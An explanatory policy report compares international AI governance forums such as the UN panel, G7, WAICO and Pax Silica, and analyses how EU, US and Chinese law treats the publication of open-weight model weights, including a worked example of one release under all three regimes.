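| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that sign and ratify | Duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, after ratification | No separate rule |
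| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Declarations and company pledges | No | Differs from summit to summit |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government testing bodies, at first from nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for testing models | No | No rule on release |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | Joint statements | No | Favours wider access to AI |
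| APEC | 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States and China | Joint statements, by consensus | No | No rule on release |
| WAICO | 38 founding members; any state may join | Its own programmes, through a Council | The founding treaty binds states that accept it | Supports joint work on open-source ecosystems |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | Joint supply-chain projects | No | Deals with chips and minerals more than release terms |

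### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created one body to assess evidence about AI and another to discuss policy. The resolution that set them up, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), limits both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first findings in July 2026. According to its summary, the panel's *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (United Nations, 2026) aims to avoid undue optimism or pessimism. One finding is that few countries have the machines to develop AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers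 and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with each other, but it also means the panel won't advise them on whether to allow the release of a powerful model.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computers and institutions that a country needs to use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. These results suggest that the choice between development and safety, which commentators often present as a dispute between China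 and the West, also divides governments from the researchers, companies and campaigners who follow AI.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion held in late July among policy experts. Some saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and governments have not yet authorised a later session. The panel has a three-year mandate.

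UN texts are generally favourable to open models. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments counted open AI models among "digital public goods", and the 2025 resolution lists open models among the topics the Dialogue may discuss. However, openness wasn't one of the four themes the organisers chose for the Geneva meeting. Secretary-General António Guterres has gone further than the member states, though in a speech that doesn't bind any government. Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) reports that he called open source an important way to spread AI capability and praised China's experience with open models.

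UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, before governments began to disagree about the release of model weights. Nearly every state belongs to UNESCO, but the United States is due to leave at the end of December 2026.

### Groups of like-minded states

According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the Global Partnership on AI has grown to 46 member countries and the EU, and is based on the OECD's AI principles. Its founders described it as committed to human rights and shared democratic values. The principles are advice to governments. They encourage investment in open-source tools and open datasets, but a government can follow them whether or not its companies publish their models.

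The G7's Hiroshima Process addresses developers directly. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asks companies to assess risks, report what their models can and can't do, and protect the models from theft. Following the code and reporting on progress are both voluntary. Officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the G7 summit at Évian in June did not mention the process. The leaders concentrated on matters such as children's safety online, and France invited AI executives to a working lunch with them. The guests included people from Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, and Mistral, which publishes weights.

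The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone furthest in law. States that ratify its convention must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, though they have some choice over how. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Its preamble mentions extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (*Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*). The EU has signed the convention, and the European Commission has proposed that the EU also formally conclude it (*ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The convention treats open and closed models alike, so a hospital's duty to avoid discrimination, for example, doesn't depend on whether it downloaded its model or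 rents it through an API.

The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 and does more technical work. Its members, which do not include China, develop common ways to test models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. The United States had already made a similar change at home, where its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Release policy affects the members' work because an institute needs a company's agreement to test a closed model before launch but can download an open-weight model without permission. By May 2026, the American centre had such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

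### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit in 2023, followed by South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. The summits have no permanent members or staff, so each host has a lot of influence over the agenda. Britain held a "Safety Summit", France an "Action Summit" and India an "Impact Summit". *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, describes the whole series as driven by advanced economies and focused on safety standards. That description fits the first two summits better than the later ones.

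Agreement has also become harder to predict. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. In Paris, China signed a declaration calling for open and inclusive AI, among other things, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. At New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. That stack could include American models with published weights as easily as closed ones, so the aim doesn't by itself determine how American companies should release their models.

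The summits' most specific promises came from companies. At Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to protect their "proprietary and unreleased" weights. They also pledged not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself.

### WAICO

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country publicly joined for a year, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, also in Shanghai. According to the summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the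 UN Charter and seeks to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives more detail on the agreement. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council can admit other states and international organisations as observers. The organisation has three priorities:

- **Capacity-building**, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
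- **Matching supply with demand**, so that countries can find technology and partners. This includes encouraging members to build open-source ecosystems together.
- **Support for the UN**, including work on the Global Digital Compact.

None of these functions would require a member to license, inspect or restrict a model. The most consequential may be harmonising technical standards. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, says that WAICO will do this. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will adopt Chinese standards. That seems likely at first, because China is the only member whose companies develop models near the frontier, and the other governments will have fewer engineers to send to meetings. But a standard can also help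 its users. If members agree on common formats, for example, a ministry could replace a Chinese model with another one more cheaply.

WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), so Guterres's presence at the signing gave it prestige but no UN mandate. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023. He also said that AI governance could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, which is an argument for including more states but not specifically for a Chinese-led organisation.

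Five more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's page *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC listed 37 members in August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

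After signing the agreement, governments usually still have to approve it at home. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to do so. He still spoke of preparing the organisation and bringing it into operation (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*), and its foreign ministry will notify China of the decision, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

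Four months after the ceremony, WAICO had a treaty and a list of members, but China, its host, was still trying to get it running. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and announced regional cooperation centres with African and South-East Asian organisations and BRICS. China can deliver these whether or not WAICO works, so delivering them would be weak evidence that the organisation has succeeded.

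### Pax Silica

The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration of December 2025 is non-binding. Ten new partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The ten were five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina), Kazakhstan, the EU and three EU members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands). Japan, South Korea and Britain had already signed, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. More than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates. More countries support the American position than have signed Pax Silica. The United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth.

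The initiative is less legally formal than WAICO but so far has a more definite project. In July the State Department invited bids to the Pax Fund, which it had created with money meant for semiconductor security. It expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each. The recipients are to build a system that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, so that trusted shipments pass through customs faster. The first trial will be at Panama's ports.

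*WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) contrasts an American strategy of controlling key technologies alongside allies with a Chinese strategy of open models, low costs, infrastructure and cooperation with developing countries. The contrast is useful, but the two coalitions mostly deal with different parts of the same system. Pax Silica focuses on hardware, while China's offer includes models that can run on it. A government that downloads Kimi K3 still needs data-centre chips to run it, so it could reasonably want something from each side.

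Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed up to Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026 and sent officials to the Shanghai conference, but it stayed out of WAICO. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the two countries' poor relations. Indian companies still use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap. Joining a coalition and choosing a model are separate decisions, though Washington or Beijing could make one a condition of the other.

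### Forums that include both sides

BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies and has since expanded. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. Seven of its members have joined WAICO: Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. BRICS issues statements by consensus, so India's refusal to join WAICO makes it difficult for BRICS to act as WAICO's political wing. India's World expects Beijing to promote WAICO through BRICS anyway, which would require India to deal with WAICO as a non-member.

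APEC matters because the United States, China, Russia and Taiwan all belong to it. When South Korea hosted in 2025, APEC leaders agreed on an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. The American president skipped the leaders' session, where Xi promoted his plan for WAICO. China hosted in 2026, when digital and AI ministers met on 23 July and leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. APEC works by consensus and its statements are not binding, so neither meeting could have imposed a rule on publishing model weights over a member's objection.

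The G20 also includes both powers. Its 2019 AI principles, based on the OECD's, do not cover the release of model weights. The United States plans to host the next G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

### Measuring the divide

The fifteen-case study by Guey and colleagues attempts to place these forums on a single map. For each case, the researchers read a founding or central document and scored how strongly it emphasised seven families of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of those scores make up the index of orientation:

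orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also recorded who may join each body and rated the breadth of its membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal).

The four bodies that Guey and colleagues classed as admitting members by shared values all had negative scores: −1 for the Global Partnership on AI and the network of safety institutes, and −1.5 for the G7 process and the Council of Europe convention. The Bletchley summit also scored −1, and the Seoul summit −0.5. BRICS and WAICO both scored +2. The sharpest split was over development, which was a central goal in none of the eight Western and like-minded cases but in six of the other seven. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO was designed for a position that no existing organisation held, open to every state and focused on sovereignty and development.

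The general pattern is believable and agrees with what governments told the UN before Geneva. The claim that WAICO's corner of the map is empty is weaker, because UNESCO's recommendation has universal membership and an orientation of +1. The corner is empty only if it starts above +1. The formula also adds three principles but subtracts only two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development.

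The breadth scores measure entry rules more than membership. WAICO scores the maximum of 1 and the Global Partnership 0.5, yet the Partnership is currently broader, with 46 member countries to WAICO's 38. WAICO's open entry rules still matter to governments that other forums have rejected.

A document's openness score in the index also doesn't show whether it supports open models. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, yet it has the lowest possible overall score, −2, which requires a zero for openness. In the Chinese texts, the relevant principle is "open cooperation", which could refer to trade as well as to releasing models.

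Guey and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their fifteen cases are a small sample of a field with more than a hundred institutions. They did the coding themselves and did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. They also had to code WAICO from its proposed design in June 2026, before it existed as an organisation, and compare that design with negotiated legal texts. WAICO's score of one on their five-point scale for organisational machinery is already out of date. It would now be at least two, since WAICO has a founding treaty and a defined membership, and a working secretariat would add another point.

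They also predicted that WAICO's members would come mainly from developing countries that Western-led bodies had left out, that its founding terms would impose no political test, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership. The first two predictions have held, although China's stated plans made them fairly safe. The third was riskier and has mostly held too. Of the 37 members that SESEC listed, three (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to both organisations. Two camps may be forming, but some smaller members still join bodies in both. Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes and then signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia, one of the first signatories of the Council of Europe's convention, joined WAICO within weeks of its launch.

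### What the forums want from open models

The clearest difference over openness is between the G7 and WAICO. The G7's Hiroshima code advises developers to secure their model weights, algorithms and servers against theft and tampering. The G7 was thinking about companies whose rivals might steal their secrets. WAICO's founders want members to build open-source ecosystems together, and had in mind countries that have no model of their own.

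These aims are partly compatible. A developer can guard its weights during testing and publish them afterwards, which the Seoul pledge allows because it covers only proprietary or unreleased weights. The aims conflict when a model is too dangerous to publish but would be very useful to poorer countries. The G7's advice and the Seoul thresholds give a developer some reason to withhold such a model. WAICO's priorities include a general commitment to safety, but they support open source without specifying when a model should be withheld.

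China's own position is also more complicated than its diplomacy suggests. In Shanghai, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) takes as a reference to the American approach. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects Beijing's wish to set rules for AI with the recent success of Chinese models. At home, the government controls content, algorithms and cross-border data flows. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, therefore describes Chinese policy as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities". This describes the motive fairly, but motive matters less once users have the weights. A university in Nairobi that has downloaded a Chinese model can modify it in ways Beijing would dislike, and WAICO has no power to prevent this.

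No international forum has set a common threshold above which developers must keep a model's weights closed, or guaranteed that they may publish the weights of any model below it. A company deciding whether to release a model must therefore rely mainly on the laws of the countries where it operates.

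## How the European Union, the United States and China regulate open models

Model weights published in Hangzhou or San Francisco are immediately available in Paris, so several countries' laws can apply to one release. The EU exempts all but the largest open models from some duties. US federal law places very few restrictions on publishing models, though Congress is trying to keep Chinese models out of government. China regulates the AI services that companies offer to its public, and in October 2026 it proposed treating the publication of its most powerful models as an export.

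### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them.

Openness makes little difference to the rules for systems. Article 2 exempts a system with a free and open-source licence, but not if the system is high-risk, uses a prohibited practice, or must tell people they are dealing with a machine. The program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so it has to meet the same requirements whether its developer sells it or gives it away.

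Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. These two requirements remain because, according to the Act's recitals, a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing much about the data used to train it. Open developers based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

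To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Developers don't have to publish the training data, so the Act's standard for open source is looser than the one programmers use. But under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or limits use above a certain number of users. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement, so K3 probably doesn't qualify, whatever its size.

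### The threshold for systemic risk

The exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk", the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. The Commission's guidelines accept a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

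K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so a model of that design would cross the threshold after training on roughly 16 trillion tokens. That amount is not unusual, since the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold.

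The developer of a model in this category must meet every obligation in Article 53, even if the model has an open licence. Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

The threshold is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, but computing is a crude measure of danger. Distillation can give a model abilities that would have taken far more computing to develop from scratch, and such a model may stay under 10^25 operations and keep its exemption. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to deal with this, but officials would probably notice such a model only after people had downloaded it.

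The rules for people who alter an open model have a similar gap. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if they use more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it may break other laws, but the Act's duties for models stay with the original developer.

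### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of open models below the threshold do not need to follow the transparency chapter, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

For an open developer above the threshold, the safety chapter matters most. It calls for safeguards that suit the way the developer plans to release the model and that withstand deliberate attack, including fine-tuning. This is difficult to achieve when anyone can alter the model's weights. A developer that can't make the safeguards last has to show that the risk is acceptable without them.

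The Code's commitment to protect model weights from theft applies only until the developer publishes or securely deletes them, so it does not conflict with open release. The security commitment also does not apply to any model less capable than one that people can already download.

Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the Code, but calls it "a highly contested and non-binding instrument" and considers it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Apart from Mistral, the Code's early supporters were largely companies that keep their strongest models closed.

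The duties come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that refuse to sign the Code. Those companies have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not to K3, which had to comply from its first day on the European market.

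The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but for an open model the order would apply only to the official download and the developer's own hosting in Europe.

The main later change to the Act postpones its duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the EU's legislators agreed on new dates in May 2026, with most of these duties starting in December 2027. The proposal did not change the exemption for open models or the 10^25 presumption.

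### The American rule on weights, and its withdrawal

The US government has tried once to control model weights through a general rule. The Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, with exceptions for companies from close allies. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites the framework as an example of Washington treating countries differently according to how sensitive it considers them.

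The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little if an equally good one is free to download. Every strong open release, from any country, would have narrowed what the rule controlled. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

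US export regulations would not have covered open models even without this exemption. They do not apply to technology that its owner has made available to the public without restricting its further circulation, for example by posting it on a public website. Publishing a model's weights therefore takes them outside the rules, but a company that emails unpublished weights to one foreign customer is still subject to the rules.

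The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged the release of open models. It said the country needed leading open models "founded on American values" and that the decision to release a model was up to its developer. It proposed giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models. It also told the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The plan instructs federal agencies but gives developers no legal right to publish.

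### What Washington controls now

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could still restrict a model without a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented because it applied both to the models and to providing access to them. Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that the government later lifted the restrictions.

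The letter to Anthropic concerned closed models, so it did not settle whether officials can stop a company from publishing weights. But it does make the American position less permissive than the Action Plan suggests, because the department can send a similar letter to a developer that is still deciding whether to publish.

The current US debate over Chinese open models is about government purchasing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban on their commercial use in October 2026. Rumours had circulated that the government would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names, for allegedly distilling American models, but it had not done so.

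Congress had already told the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Two newer proposals would go further:

- **The China FIREWALL Act**, introduced in the House on 1 October 2026, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. It has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
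- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027** would require the Defense Department to prohibit a wider range of Chinese models, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi. It would extend to "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model.

Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote. Both matter for open models because they would affect American firms that use them. An American software company can legally download a Chinese model, fine-tune it and sell the result. Under the House bill, it could lose its federal customers for doing so, even if it ran the model on its own machines and sent no data to China. Zhou expects some contractors to avoid Chinese models for this reason, even without a ban on private use.

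Some US states also regulate open models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. California's law does not exempt open developers, and the other two appear not to either. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. It counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so developers must publish much the same safety information whether they offer a model for download or through an API. The one difference is that large developers must explain how they secure weights only if the weights are "unreleased", so they remain free to release a model's weights.

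### China's rules for services at home

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers these services to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, prevent illegal content and uphold what the measures call core socialist values. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

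The measures contain no exemption for open models, but they exclude companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. They therefore seem not to cover a laboratory that only uploads weights, but they do cover a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights. Most large Chinese developers publish weights internationally and also run a regulated chatbot in China, to which they can add filters that the published version lacks.

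China's export rules are separate. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, describe two parallel systems. One controls listed goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The other is a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* defines a technology export as moving technology from China abroad through trade, investment or cooperation. Exporters can freely export a technology that isn't in the catalogue after registering the contract.

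The government revises the catalogue from time to time. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation, the 2025 revision added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, a field in which China leads.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The AI entries include large models, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and chip design.

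The draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Chan notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size. 玉渊谭天 mentions two further criteria: training with more than 10^26 operations and abilities in the world's top ten. The top-ten criterion will be awkward to apply because a model can drop out within weeks when foreign companies release better ones, and different tests produce different rankings.

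A model can also fall under the draft because of its training data. Chinese law distinguishes "core data", which bears on national security and the economy's foundations, from less sensitive "important data". 玉渊谭天 explains that the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data, regardless of the models' size. These rules might affect a model trained on a ministry's internal records but are unlikely to affect one trained on public web pages.

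Other entries in the draft depend on what the technology is for. The draft would restrict agents above a certain performance level and prohibit those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also prohibit technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI that helps find software flaws. A strong general-purpose coding model may be able to do both, so if officials read these entries broadly, the rules could cover open models that their developers never intended for hacking.

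The draft treats each way of supplying a restricted model to foreigners differently, as the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters explain:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
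| Other local deployment abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| Publication of the weights | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Jakarta sends a request to a machine in China, the model's weights stay in China. American officials used nearly the opposite test in June, when they required Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could use models that stayed on its own machines. The Chinese draft is milder than Beijing's earlier discussions suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

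### Is publishing weights an export?

Under China's draft export controls, releasing a model's weights openly counts as an export when the weights contain a listed technology. The ministry includes "open-sourcing" AI technology among the exports that would get automatic licences, which implies that it is an export. It calls this arrangement 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) similarly says that models developers have already opened are outside the controls and that future open releases can get automatic licences.

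Under China's rules, publishing a restricted model is easier than selling a private copy abroad. A developer needs an ordinary licence to install the model on a foreign bank's computers, but qualifies for an automatic licence if it releases the model to everyone. This difference makes more sense if the government wants foreigners to use Chinese models and wants advance notice of each release, rather than only wanting to keep the technology in China.

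Even an automatic licence gives the government advance notice it did not have before, because a developer has to report a release before making it. Officials could then ask for a delay or stop granting automatic licences for a category of model. Automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies. A developer cannot legally publish a model in the prohibited category, because the ministry cannot license its export.

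The October announcement did not itself amend the catalogue. The ministries took comments until 15 November and set no date for the final version. But the registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license foreign use, or pass control to a foreign owner. They must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value. The form suits an ordinary sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient and usually no price.

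玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes this as clearance. That slightly overstates it, because the interim rule provides for registration and does not mention approval. Two quick registrations by leading companies show that the procedure need not stop an open release, but they are weaker evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them.

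Officials and state media stress that the rules apply equally to all countries. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) repeats the ministry's statement that the revision targets no particular country, and 玉渊谭天 contrasts it with American rules that sort countries into groups. But the ministry promises "more convenience" for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint training, sharing technology and making rules. Governments outside WAICO would not get that help. The preference is small so far because open releases are available to everyone, but it would matter for private deployments, which need an ordinary licence.

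### One model under all three systems

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and trains it on 20 trillion tokens of public text. By the Commission's formula, this takes about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The company wants to publish the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence in January 2027. Suppose also that China has adopted its draft unchanged by then.

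| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the rules apply | Training took more than 10^25 operations | The developer is Chinese | The model has more than 2 trillion parameters |
| Before publication | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and write documentation | No federal duty | Report the release and get an automatic licence |
| After publication | Report serious incidents and keep the documentation current | No federal duty; agencies and contractors may have to avoid the model | No export duty for the public weights; separate duties for anyone who runs a public service |

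The company has to meet the EU's requirements first. It must notify the Commission once it can foresee crossing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which may be months before training ends. Its free licence doesn't exempt it, because the model is above that threshold. It needs a representative in the EU, a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data, and tests of what the model could do after someone has fine-tuned it. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the company has to reduce that risk before publishing, which for an open model may mean not publishing at all.

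The Chinese step is shorter. The company reports the release, receives its licence and uploads the files. It must also file its chatbot with the Chinese authorities and filter the chatbot's answers. Both duties apply to the chatbot service, so the company can meet them without changing the weights that Europeans download.

American federal law doesn't require anything of the company when it publishes the model. California's SB 53 doesn't apply either, because its threshold is 10^26 operations, eight times as much computing as the model used. If Congress passes the House bill, federal agencies won't be able to use the model, and companies won't be able to sell them software built on it. The developer couldn't avoid this by passing a safety test or changing the licence, because the restriction depends on where the model comes from.

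Most of these requirements differ without conflicting. A company can notify Brussels, report to Beijing and forgo sales to the Pentagon, all for the same release. The differences in how each system measures models are mostly a nuisance, and neither the EU's compute threshold nor China's parameter limit is simply stricter than the other. If the company had used 10 trillion tokens, training its model would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations and the EU's presumption would not have applied, but China would still have restricted the model for its size. A model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would be subject to the full European duties but remain far below China's limit.

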